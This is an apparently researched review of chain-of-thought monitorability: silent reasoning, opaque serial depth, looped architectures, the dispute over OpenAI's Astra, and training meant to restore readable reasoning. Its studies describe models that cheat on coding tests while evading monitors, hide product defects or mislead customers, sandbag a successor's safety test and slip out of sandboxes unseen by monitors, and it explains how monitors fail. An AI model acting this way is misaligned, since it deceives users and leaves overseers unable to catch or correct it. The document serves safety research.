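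A model may also leave part of its depth unused. Vegesna and Dahal (2026) point out in *Computational depth is all you need* that many layers in a typical transformer contribute very little, and that the deeper ones tend towards doing nothing. They estimate the depth a model uses by reading its prediction after each layer and finding where this gets close to the final prediction. If better training makes idle layers useful, the model can perform more steps of computation with the same number of layers.

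### Perplexity and silent reasoning

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. It produces a base model, which developers then train further. Perplexity measures how well the base model predicts. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its perplexity over N tokens is:

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

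Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better, but two models' perplexities are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way.

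Pretraining directly rewards models for computing results without writing out the steps. A web page might contain "17 × 23 = 391" with no working, and a model that can calculate the product within a forward pass will predict the result better than one that can't. Human writing leaves out many such steps, so to get better at predicting it, a model has to get better at doing some of them internally.

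The November 2026 study by Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers found that lower base-model perplexity improves reasoning without a chain of thought (no-CoT), and that some architectural changes do too. The researchers used no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as "imperfect proxies" for monitorability.

A model's no-CoT capability can make it seem less or more monitorable than it is, because the model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, and a monitor can fail even when the written reasoning is necessary. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, for example, two small models chose the answer favoured by a hint on some questions only when they reasoned in writing, and the monitor still missed the hint's influence in some of these cases.

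In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiled evidence that models with better perplexity are consistently more capable without a chain of thought. It urged all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has already done. According to *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (Barlark, 2026), a satirical summary written by an AI model, the post estimates that an internal OpenAI model can, without visible reasoning, do tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with a plausible range of 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend continued, models would reach hour-long tasks in 2027.

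According to Barlark, the compilation also measured the perplexity of 25 open-weight models on one alignment team's internal code, documents and Slack messages. The models are unlikely to have seen this private text in training, so memorisation is unlikely to explain how well they predicted it. But a correlation between models does not isolate the effect of perplexity, because newer models also differ in size, data and later training.

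Perplexity also fails to capture a good part of recent progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity. Newer models still scored higher on a general capabilities index, and their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Some of that gain may come from better use of written reasoning, which would not make the models better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models.

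### Counting the steps nobody can read

The limit that an architecture places on silent reasoning is easier to know in advance than perplexity, which is a property of a trained model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the largest number of steps a model can take in a row without producing anything a person can interpret. If a CoT counts as readable and the model's internal activations do not, a transformer with 100 layers has an opaque serial depth of about 100. Running the same 100 layers twice before picking each token raises it to about 200.

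A strict count is higher because each layer has to add up many numbers, and adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. The depth of a transformer with L layers, a context of T tokens and lists of D numbers grows in proportion to L(log T + log D). Doubling the context adds only about one round of addition per layer, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total depth.

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a Google model that revises a draft over several rounds instead of writing one token at a time. The upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth is 23,571 steps if people can interpret what it passes from one round to the next, and 608,016 steps if they cannot. These bounds are 1.1 and 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B.

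Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for deciding this before training starts. A point in the model counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

- Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The developer has not added outputs without a human meaning, such as new symbols or lists of numbers.
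- The developer has not modified the model to use the text as a code for something else, such as its own activations.

To measure depth, they represent the model as a circuit in which each gate turns two 32-bit values into one, and count the gates on the longest path between readable bottlenecks. The circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. Without this cap, a huge lookup table could replace a long calculation and make the model look shallow.

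By this measure, the depth of open-weight models mostly follows their layer count and has grown slowly in recent years. Sheffield and colleagues expect this to continue if developers keep scaling ordinary transformers. But by design, their rule does not account for ordinary reinforcement learning, including harsh length penalties, even if that training makes the CoT illegible. A model that writes gibberish can therefore have the same depth as one that writes clear English. The measure gives an upper bound on how much hidden sequential work a model could do between pieces of text, but researchers need other tests to find out whether the text is useful.

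### From text to continuous vectors

An ordinary transformer has to put a result into words whenever a calculation runs past its last layer. Recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, postpones that moment by running some or all of the layers several times. Geiping and colleagues built a 3.5-billion-parameter model of this kind in 2025, which repeats only a block of middle layers. If Lₗₒₒₚ layers run R times and Lfixed layers run once, the effective depth is:

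Lfixed + R × Lₗₒₒₚ

For example, a model with 20 layers that run once and 80 that run twice has an effective depth of 20 + 2 × 80 = 180. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B-Thinking loops all 48 of its layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Looping reuses weights, so it adds computation without making the model larger.

A looped model still writes its reasoning one token at a time and continues from what it has written. A monitor can still read this text, but the model may do more computation for each token, so it can leave out more of its intermediate results.

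Models that reason in continuous vectors don't write that reasoning as text. In COCONUT, a design Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model feeds the vector from its final layer back in as its next input without first turning it into a token. It can do this many times in a row, and each round adds another pass through all the model's layers.

| Design | Unread steps in a model with 100 layers | What a monitor can read |
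|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | About 100 before each token | Text that has to carry any longer calculation |
| All layers run twice | About 200 before each token | Text that can skip more of the steps |
| 1,000 continuous vectors in a row | About 100,000 | The answer, and any text before or after the vectors |
| Lasting memory made of activations | No fixed limit | Actions, and text that may leave out most of the reasoning |

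The memory has no fixed limit because its contents may come from any amount of earlier hidden computation. Sheffield and colleagues describe a hybrid design, the "full-bandwidth" transformer, which carries an internal state forward alongside the text. Such a model could produce a normal-looking CoT while doing the important computation in its internal state, so the presence of readable text would be weak evidence of how much the model relied on it.

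Developers have a strong incentive to move down this table. Vegesna and Dahal, who favour much deeper networks, calculate that picking a token compresses an internal state of roughly 100,000 bits into about 17 bits. Frontier models still have around 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years ago, although developers have increased the computation used for written reasoning 10,000-fold. Their method for training deeper networks matched ordinary transformers with 1.6 times less computing power in runs of about 10²⁰ operations. They project a 3.1-fold saving at 10²⁶ operations, extrapolating across a millionfold increase in scale. If the saving is real, a developer that turned it down would be at a serious disadvantage. Vegesna and Dahal still recommend scaling written reasoning together with depth, at least until researchers can reliably translate hidden reasoning into words.

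### Does looping make a model harder to monitor?

The best direct evidence comes from small models. Wang and colleagues ran two Ouro models, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, at four, six and eight loops, which changed their depth without changing their weights. At each depth, they did intervention evaluations with hints such as a user's guess at the answer.

Extra loops made a difference mainly when the researchers told the models to conceal the hint, and only on three of the eight tasks. In the smaller model, going from four loops to eight lowered the monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Changes in accuracy or reasoning length did not fully explain the declines.

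The researchers also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. This comparison is noisier because the models also differed in training data and writing style.

The results also need some caution because the researchers ran each question only four times per condition. They kept every question on which the hint had a positive measured effect at all three depths, so a useless hint could look effective by chance, as in OpenAI's original method. Requiring three positive effects makes this less likely. Eight loops is twice the Ouro models' default, so the experiment does not show what would happen to a model that had used eight loops throughout training.

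### The dispute over Astra

In the week OpenAI released Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. A person with knowledge of Astra's development told the site that the technique had improved performance and that models using it would reveal less of their thinking. The article said this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, and that the greater worry was that OpenAI or a competitor would push the technique further.

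According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI disputed the report and said that Astra wrote out less of its reasoning than earlier models, but that this was unintentional. Some commentators still understood OpenAI to accept that Astra used limited recurrence. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report on monitorability.

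Pachocki responded, in a statement quoted by Sheffield and colleagues, that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count. If it was close to the usual 100, Astra's depth could be up to about 200, which would fit either an ordinary transformer with more layers or a 100-layer model that runs all its layers twice. The statement doesn't settle whether Astra loops, but if it is accurate, it rules out anything like long reasoning in continuous vectors. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, was relieved by the clarification and described the change as only a minor increase in opaque serial depth.

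OpenAI attributes most of the decline to capability. Korbak, who worked there at the time, said the company believed the drop came from a jump in intelligence, not from architectural changes or direct pressure on the CoT. He added that across several generations of models, their control over their reasoning correlated strongly with how well they performed without a CoT. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that better pretraining had made models much smarter without any written reasoning, and that they were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

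Critics accept that greater capability explains part of the decline but doubt that it explains all of it. UK AISI's estimate of the no-CoT horizon in mathematics rose more than eightfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, well above the earlier trend. The perplexity compilation also supports this doubt. Barlark reports that Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the prediction of a line fitted to earlier models on one benchmark, and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about 8 above on another. OpenAI's analysis had put Astra on trend, but it included Astra when fitting the line. Leaving Astra out is a fairer test of whether it is unusual, because an unusual point pulls the fitted line towards itself.

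The gap is weaker evidence than its size suggests. If the earlier models happened to lie close to the line, even a modest departure would be many standard deviations, and the trend may curve at perplexities lower than those models reached. Contamination of the test problems could also have inflated Astra's results. The gap shows only that perplexity does not fully predict Astra's silent reasoning. Looping could be the cause, but so could better training data or changes after pretraining, which Ivanov's results suggest can raise capability substantially at the same perplexity.

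Doubling a model's depth could in principle much more than double its time horizon. A model with 100 layers cannot solve a problem that needs 150 sequential steps, but one with 200 layers may solve it easily. Depth is a less obvious explanation for Astra's greater control over its reasoning, because OpenAI found that this control rose during reinforcement learning, when the architecture would normally stay the same. Different parts of the decline may therefore have different causes.

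What developers can do about the decline depends on its cause. If looping caused much of it, OpenAI could reverse that part by giving up the technique, but would lose some performance. If greater capability caused it, every developer that builds a stronger model will face the same problem, even with an ordinary transformer.

OpenAI could separate the explanations by training a looped model and an ordinary one on the same data with the same computing power, then measuring their perplexity and no-CoT horizons. If the looped model had a longer no-CoT horizon at equal perplexity, looping would have an effect beyond making the model a better predictor. The comparison should also include models with equal computing power but different perplexities, because looping may also lower perplexity, and that part of its effect would look like ordinary progress in pretraining.

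If Astra does loop, OpenAI could also run it with fewer loops and see whether its no-CoT horizon falls back towards Sol's. This would take less compute than training new models, but the result would be harder to interpret because a model that has learned to rely on its loops may malfunction with fewer. When Wang and colleagues cut the Ouro models from four loops to two, the models often repeated themselves on difficult tasks.

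Tasks without shortcuts, such as repeated squaring, offer another way to test whether a model has more stored knowledge or greater depth. If the improvement comes mainly from knowledge, the model should gain a lot on ordinary mathematics but little on repeated squaring. A deeper model should also complete more squarings in a row. An ordinary model that had learned to use its idle layers would show some of the same improvement, so the test would work best if the developer also published the number of layers and loops. Testing Astra on problems written after its training ended would show how much of AISI's estimate came from contamination.

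Outsiders can do little of this because OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture and does not offer the public a version that answers without reasoning. OpenAI's claim that capability caused most of the decline is consistent with the general link between perplexity and silent reasoning, but that link does not explain why Astra is so far above the earlier trend.

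## Can training protect or restore monitorability?

Researchers have trained open models of up to 120 billion parameters to write more monitorable reasoning, and have partly repaired models whose reasoning had become misleading. They have not shown that the reasoning of a model trained this way would stay monitorable when the model had an incentive to hide something.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

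Penalising bad thoughts can teach a model to stop writing them. Bakker and Anwar instead reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about what the model does next. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose a coding agent cheats on half of its attempts at a task. Someone who knows only the task has one bit of uncertainty about whether the agent will cheat on the next attempt, the same as for a fair coin toss. If the CoT always shows whether the agent is about to cheat, reading it removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information is one bit. If the agent writes the same plan every time, the mutual information is zero.

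For a prompt X, a CoT Z and an output O, the mutual information is written I(O; Z | X). The idea of rewarding it comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. If Y is the property a monitor looks for, such as cheating, and depends only on the prompt and output, then:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

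I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the CoT reveals about cheating, and the other term measures how much it reveals about the rest of the output. A CoT that has no mutual information with the output cannot help a monitor, but a CoT can also reveal a lot about the output, such as the names of the variables in a program, and nothing about cheating. Rewarding the total mutual information has the advantage that nobody has to specify Y in advance, so the training might also expose kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of.

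The reward needs no labels and no monitor. In reinforcement learning, the model already attempts each task several times. For each output o, the developer calculates how likely the model is to write it after its own CoT z, and how likely on average after each of the n CoTs in the group:

r = (1/|o|) × [log π(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σ π(o | x, zₖ))]

Here |o| is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose there are four attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the other three. The average is 0.25, so the part in square brackets is log(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If all four CoTs made the output equally likely, the bracketed part would be log 1, or 0.

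Bakker and Anwar cap the reward for the most informative quarter of CoTs in each group, so that training concentrates on the others. They also try to prevent private codes. An agent that always wrote "I'll be honest" before cheating and "I'll cheat" before working honestly would have one bit of mutual information too. Bakker and Anwar therefore penalise the model for responding to a given CoT differently from how it did before this training. The model can still change which CoTs it writes.

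The reward gives a model no incentive to disclose a habit that never varies. Yan and Hewitt's models learned to favour Gemini's responses whatever the prompt said. If a model does this on every attempt, its verdict is equally predictable from every CoT, so a CoT that mentions the bias gets no higher reward.

### Repairing three damaged models

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models that they had first made harder to monitor.

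They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to give shorter responses. On difficult science questions, its median CoT shrank from 881 tokens to 261. Its monitorability score, which combines Emmons and colleagues' grades for legibility and coverage, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training raised the score to 3.66, recovering 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the token savings.

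Across three sets of questions and several training settings, recovery ranged from 11.5% to 78.9%, and the highest figure came from a model that had lost about two-thirds of its savings. This is less than the "most or all" in the paper's abstract. Simply rewarding longer CoTs worked about as well, so this experiment provides little evidence about the value of mutual information itself.

The second model, with 7 billion parameters, had learned to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor. Here the method clearly did better than a reward for length:

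| Training | Attempts that cheated | Attempts solved properly | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (damaged model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Full method without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, but because the model also cheated less, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to roughly 17%. In one task, which was to convert degrees to radians, the damaged model explained the general formula in its CoT and then produced a program that worked only for the two angles in the visible tests. A repaired model produced much the same program, but wrote in its CoT that it was "only handling these specific cases".

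Most of the improvement in behaviour came from the plans the model wrote. When the researchers gave the damaged model CoTs from the repaired models, it solved 47.6% of the tasks properly, compared with 12.0% when it used its own. The damaged model could already turn an honest plan into a correct program, and the repair training made it write such plans more often.

The third model was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects from customers. It denied the defect in 55.6% of the conversations about a faulty product, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After the training, it denied the defect in 24.5% of the conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

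The same reward may also prevent damage to monitorability. Anwar and colleagues trained models on three tasks with exploitable graders while also rewarding them for satisfying a CoT monitor, and the models learned to cheat and mislead the monitor. When the researchers added the mutual-information reward, the model trained on programming stopped cheating, and the one trained on mathematics never started. On the third task, translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, cheating became less common but did not stop. In mathematics and Lean, the reasoning became misleading even when the researchers rewarded only the task result, which is further evidence that training on outcomes alone can harm monitorability.

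### Teaching models to say what influenced them

Mutual-information training leaves open what a CoT should reveal. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models specifically to explain how something in the prompt affected them. They built pairs of tasks that differed only in an added piece of evidence, a suggested answer, pressure to do badly or an incentive to deceive. They then compared three kinds of training:

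- In supervised fine-tuning, a copy of the model got private instructions to explain how it used or rejected the added material. The model then learned to imitate that copy's responses without seeing the instructions.
- In reinforcement learning, a judge checked the answer and the CoT separately. The model earned 4 points if the answer showed the targeted behaviour and the CoT attributed it to the added material. It lost 2 points if only one of these was true, and got 0 if neither was.
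- In self-distillation, the model wrote its own responses. A frozen copy with the private instructions then showed which tokens it would have preferred at each point in the reasoning, and training moved the model towards those preferences.

Fu and colleagues applied each method to three open models with 4, 9 and 24 billion parameters. They tested the trained models on 12 tasks from a separate benchmark, using three monitors that had not supplied the training rewards. The average monitorability score rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 30.5 points on a 100-point scale, with the largest in the 24-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning. The 9-billion-parameter model never gained more than 6 points.

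These scores give the monitor the benefit of the doubt. Take the professor's note that raises the share of B answers from 30% to 60%, and so causes at least half of them. Suppose it causes exactly 50 of 100 B answers, and the monitor attributes 60 of the 100 to the note. At best, those 60 include all 50 that the note caused. At worst, they include the 50 that the model would have given anyway and only 10 that the note caused, so the monitor's real recall is 20%. If q is the share of B answers the monitor flags and R is the smallest share the note could have caused, the true recall lies between these bounds:

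max(0, (q + R − 1)/R) ≤ recall ≤ min(1, q/R)

OpenAI's original score uses only the upper bound. Fu and colleagues also calculated a score with the lower bound, and it rose in 26 of the 27 combinations. For a single task, the choice of bound can reverse the result. After self-distillation, the smallest model's score on logic questions with suggested answers rose 12.5 points with the upper bound but fell 6.2 with the lower.

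A more basic problem is that the reinforcement-learning reward gives 0 points to a model that resists an incentive to deceive and answers honestly, but 4 to one that deceives and explains why. In one example, the 9-billion-parameter model had to market a VPN app that secretly collected its users' data. Before training, its CoT rejected the deception, but its answer advertised privacy anyway. After reinforcement learning, it still advertised privacy, and reasoned that its instruction "overrides the ethical implications of the deception". A monitor can detect the deception much more easily after training, but customers would still be misled. A developer using such a reward would also have to train against the deception itself.

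### The monitorability tax

Developers can also choose a smaller model and have it reason for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al.) found that such a model can match a larger one's capabilities and be easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. The paper calls this extra cost the monitorability tax.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens, while a model with 20 billion parameters needs 15,000. Writing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so the larger model uses about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations and the smaller one about 6 × 10¹⁴. With the smaller model, the developer pays for 50% more computation and the user waits for 7.5 times as many tokens, but the monitor gets a much more detailed record.

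*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* argues that smaller models have to write down more of their reasoning because they can do less in each forward pass. It proposes a design that varies the amount of computation and trains the model to write out more of its thinking where possible, but its results are preliminary. OpenAI found in its tests of open models that smaller models also tend to have less control over the content of their reasoning.

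Using a smaller model that reasons at greater length only works if that model can solve the problem. The extra reasoning can also be rambling, as it was when Xiong and colleagues raised the length limit in training. They also found that training their 1.5-billion-parameter model on instruction following made it highly monitorable but considerably worse at its tasks.

Developers are under commercial pressure to shorten models' reasoning, but this may harm monitorability less than they fear. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods of shortening reasoning on open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Monitors still detected the influence of a user's opinion or a misleading medical cue about as often as before, except when the reasoning was shortened very heavily. One likely reason is that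 a model can acknowledge such an influence in a single sentence.

Faithfulness declined more. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it by how much a CoT helped other models predict the trained model's answers to similar questions. It fell in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models had become less consistent. One model originally predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else. After training, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for diabetic glucose levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. Its CoTs still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. In another setting, though, the CoT became 65% shorter and faithfulness improved, so a developer can sometimes save tokens without reducing either measure.

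### Could the openness be a performance?

Rewarding informative reasoning still puts optimisation pressure on the CoT, which OpenAI and Anthropic try to avoid. A model might learn to sound candid about small things while leaving out important ones. Its CoT would then seem more trustworthy even though it had become less so.

Bakker and Anwar's main reply is that their reward involves no monitor, so the model does not learn what a particular monitor misses. Text that sounds candid also gets no reward unless it helps predict the output. They acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't manipulate its CoT.

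A model could earn the reward without reasoning more openly by copying its output into the CoT. In the programming experiment, 34.7% of the repaired models' CoTs contained such copies, but deleting them lowered the monitor's recall only from 37.4% to 35.6%. In a separate check, a language model judged that 78.6% of the programs followed the plan in the CoT, up from 6.8% before the training. Cutting the CoT short also changed the result more often than before, so the model seemed to rely more on its reasoning.

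The evidence was weaker when Bakker and Anwar trained an undamaged 7-billion-parameter model on harmful requests. Monitors became better at predicting from partial CoTs whether the model's responses would be safe, but the reasoning did not clearly influence those responses any more than before.

To test the effect of telling a model about its reward, Anwar and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-120B with prompts that described the scoring and, in one case, explained how to exploit it. A judge found explicit attempts to game the reward in only about 1% of responses. But the share of CoTs that contained at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 26% with the detailed explanation, and to 55% with a vaguer one. They conclude that current models do not seem to game the reward. The increase in copying casts some doubt on this, because the model's reasoning changed when the prompt described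 the scoring, and a judge that looks for stated intentions would miss any gaming not stated in the CoT.

The objection applies more strongly to Fu and colleagues' training, because its targets and rewards favour explicit statements about influence. Their tests with other monitors show that the models had not just learned to satisfy one particular monitor. A model that always said the added material had influenced it would also lose points for false alarms. But all three monitors looked for the same kind of statement, so the same misleading statements could mislead all three. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the trained models could still conceal an influence when told to, and they do not claim that the reasoning became more faithful.

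Results from prompting suggest that pushing models to be more open could increase reporting without revealing the most serious misbehaviour. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to AI and human monitors. The models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it. Stronger instructions made them use the tools more, but they never reported high-severity misbehaviour, so a developer who only counted reports would have overestimated the improvement.

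The most direct evidence on concealment comes from CoT controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about its reasoning. Compression roughly doubled this rate for GPT-OSS-120B, from 3.2% to 6.1% after adjusting for length. Bakker and Anwar's repair made the reasoning more complete but did not reverse the increase, with the rate between 6.0% and 7.0% afterward.

### From open models to frontier training

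Frontier developers train their models for much longer, and on more varied tasks, than these experiments did. Bakker and Anwar do not know whether the gains would survive further training or adaptation by the model. The method would also take a lot of compute for agents. With eight attempts at a task, the developer has to score each output after each of the eight CoTs, or 64 calculations in all. That is manageable for a short answer, but an agent may take dozens of actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones.

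The method does address one of the problems OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra, which often writes empty or nearly empty CoTs. An empty CoT reveals nothing about the output, so the reward would favour attempts with informative CoTs. But Astra would probably still be able to solve the same problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon already shows this combination. According to Bakker and Anwar, it generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when instructed.

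Rewarding informative reasoning strengthens a model's propensity to think in writing, but further training or a different incentive could change that propensity again. Using a smaller model keeps written reasoning necessary, but only on problems the model can't solve silently, and there are fewer of these as small models improve.

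## Should developers rely on written reasoning or move to other forms of monitoring?

Developers should keep models' reasoning readable while they build other forms of monitoring, because none of the alternatives can replace it yet. They should also stop treating a chain of thought that shows no sign of misbehavior as strong evidence that a model is safe. Researchers broadly agree that chain-of-thought monitoring is useful today, but they disagree about how much a long-term safety strategy should rely on it and how much performance developers should give up to preserve it.

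The disagreement became public in September 2026, after the report that GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation between words.

### Too brittle to build on

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that the CoT was always going to be too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety. He thought the effort to protect it was worthwhile, but objected to making it a principle that the CoT must stay legible, and called strategies based on that principle "definitely doomed". His reasoning seems to be that the technique will eventually stop working, and that if everyone coordinates around it, they will take lasting reassurance from it and neglect other ways of making models understandable.

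An OpenAI employee who posts as roon sees readable reasoning as a by-product of current training methods, though he stressed that he was not speaking for the alignment team. He wants developers to preserve monitorability by whatever means work. He predicted that within a year, monitors that read a model's internal activity would be at least as good as CoT monitors in every respect.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. But reasoning can be useful to a monitor without being fully faithful. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both this paper and the one by Korbak and colleagues, published in the same month, so the two positions are evidently compatible.

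Recent evidence supports Achiam's first premise. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki calls CoT monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, but says the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". He explains that OpenAI made this bet because there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise. Without one, developers can't reliably predict how the values a model learned in training will carry over to new situations, so they have to observe what the model does and thinks. Pachocki concedes that the CoT may not reveal misaligned tendencies that a model can act on without written reasoning. This gap grows as models get better at working without it.

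According to Schulz, a developer who bases a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) on CoT monitoring would have to show that the model has no dangerous capabilities without its CoT, and that monitoring can detect any dangerous capability the CoT gives it. If Astra can solve half-hour mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, the first requirement is much harder to establish for Astra than for earlier models.

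### Defending it until something equals it

Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that expecting a tool to break eventually is a bad reason to break it now, when it is useful and has no long-term replacement. Achiam answered that his claim was stronger, and that he considered the technique a fundamentally unsound basis for safety. Shavit disagreed and pointed to the research, much of it from OpenAI, on measuring how far developers can rely on the technique.

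Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the CoT the best current tool for safety and interpretability. He rejected the idea that losing it wouldn't matter because interpretability will replace it. Korbak described CoT monitoring as a core part of OpenAI's strategy with no good substitute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that strong interpretability would arrive within a year. He thought roon's prediction could still come true in an unwelcome way, if CoT monitors lost nearly all their value.

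Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind take the same side in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the company's DeepMind Institute. They describe the CoT as a window into a model's reasoning that lets overseers monitor for scheming and deception, and say developers must strive to keep that window open. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) credit their team with moving the field away from the belief that CoTs are often unfaithful.

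Developers can use a monitor without relying on it, which resolves part of this dispute. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agent runs involve sabotage. A monitor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 99 clean runs, so about half of its flags are correct and it misses 10 cases. With a new model that is harder to monitor, it catches only 50 and still wrongly flags 99. About a third of its flags are correct, so each is well worth investigating, but it now misses 50 cases instead of 10. A weakened monitor can thus remain good at finding problems even when it is no longer good at ruling them out. Shavit is therefore right that developers should keep it, and Achiam is right that they shouldn't be reassured when it flags nothing.

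OpenAI takes a similar position in the GPT-6 Astra system card, describing the model's underlying alignment as the main protection against harm in a wide release and monitoring as an additional layer. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends CoT monitoring as one layer among several. But alignment and monitoring are linked, because much of OpenAI's evidence that Astra is well aligned comes from monitors that read its CoT. If those monitors get worse, confidence in the alignment should fall too.

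### What the substitutes can reveal

For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-governmental organisations about how oversight might change. They identified more than twenty ways it could degrade. They judged that the CoT was the most informative monitoring signal available in May 2026 and that the newer methods were too immature to make up for its loss.

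An AI agent that has to write a safety test for its successor might deliberately leave out the hard questions so that the successor will pass. If it writes this plan in its CoT, a monitor can read both what the agent is doing and why.

A monitor that reads only actions has access to just the finished test, in which every question is reasonable. The omission could easily be an honest mistake. Taylor and colleagues describe action monitoring as a floor for oversight that works when the harmful act is obviously incriminating, such as deleting a security log. It is poor at detecting sandbagging and reveals little about motives. It may also be becoming less effective, since AISI found that recent models escaped from a weakly protected sandbox more often without alerting an action-only monitor.

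Monitoring both actions and reasoning is more useful than monitoring either alone. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) explains why. An agent whose actions went unwatched could do harm crudely, with little thought, and its CoT might contain nothing suspicious. If developers monitored only its actions, it could carefully work out how to make them look innocent. When they monitor both, the agent needs a subtle plan to do harm undetected, which is more likely to require reasoning that a monitor can read.

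A linear probe is the simplest way to monitor a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. Researchers collect activations from examples of, say, honest and deceptive behaviour, and fit a weight to each number so that a weighted sum separates the two groups:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The probe converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With three activations of 2, −1 and 3, weights of 0.5, 1 and 1, and b = −0.5, s is 2.5 and the probability of deception is about 92%. Real probes use thousands of activations, but the calculation still takes much less computation than running a second language model as a monitor.

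In the safety test, a probe for deception might fire even if the agent wrote nothing. It would not reveal what the deception was about, and it could miss a form of deception unlike its training examples. If all those examples came from models that researchers had told to deceive, the probe might have learned to recognise the instruction rather than the deception. Developers who trained a model against a probe would risk teaching the model to evade it, as can happen with a CoT monitor. Taylor and colleagues report that developers are starting to use linear probes in production for some purposes, which makes these probes the most mature of the methods that use a model's internals.

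Fuller interpretability aims to identify the concepts a model uses and how they combine to produce its behaviour. In principle, it could show that the agent had thought about its successor's chances while choosing the questions. It is the only substitute that could reveal an unwritten plan in roughly the detail of a CoT. So far, researchers use the more advanced tools experimentally to audit models, and Taylor and colleagues do not consider them ready for broad safety-critical use. Greenblatt is also uneasy about relying on one AI to decode another's activations, because people would struggle to check the translation.

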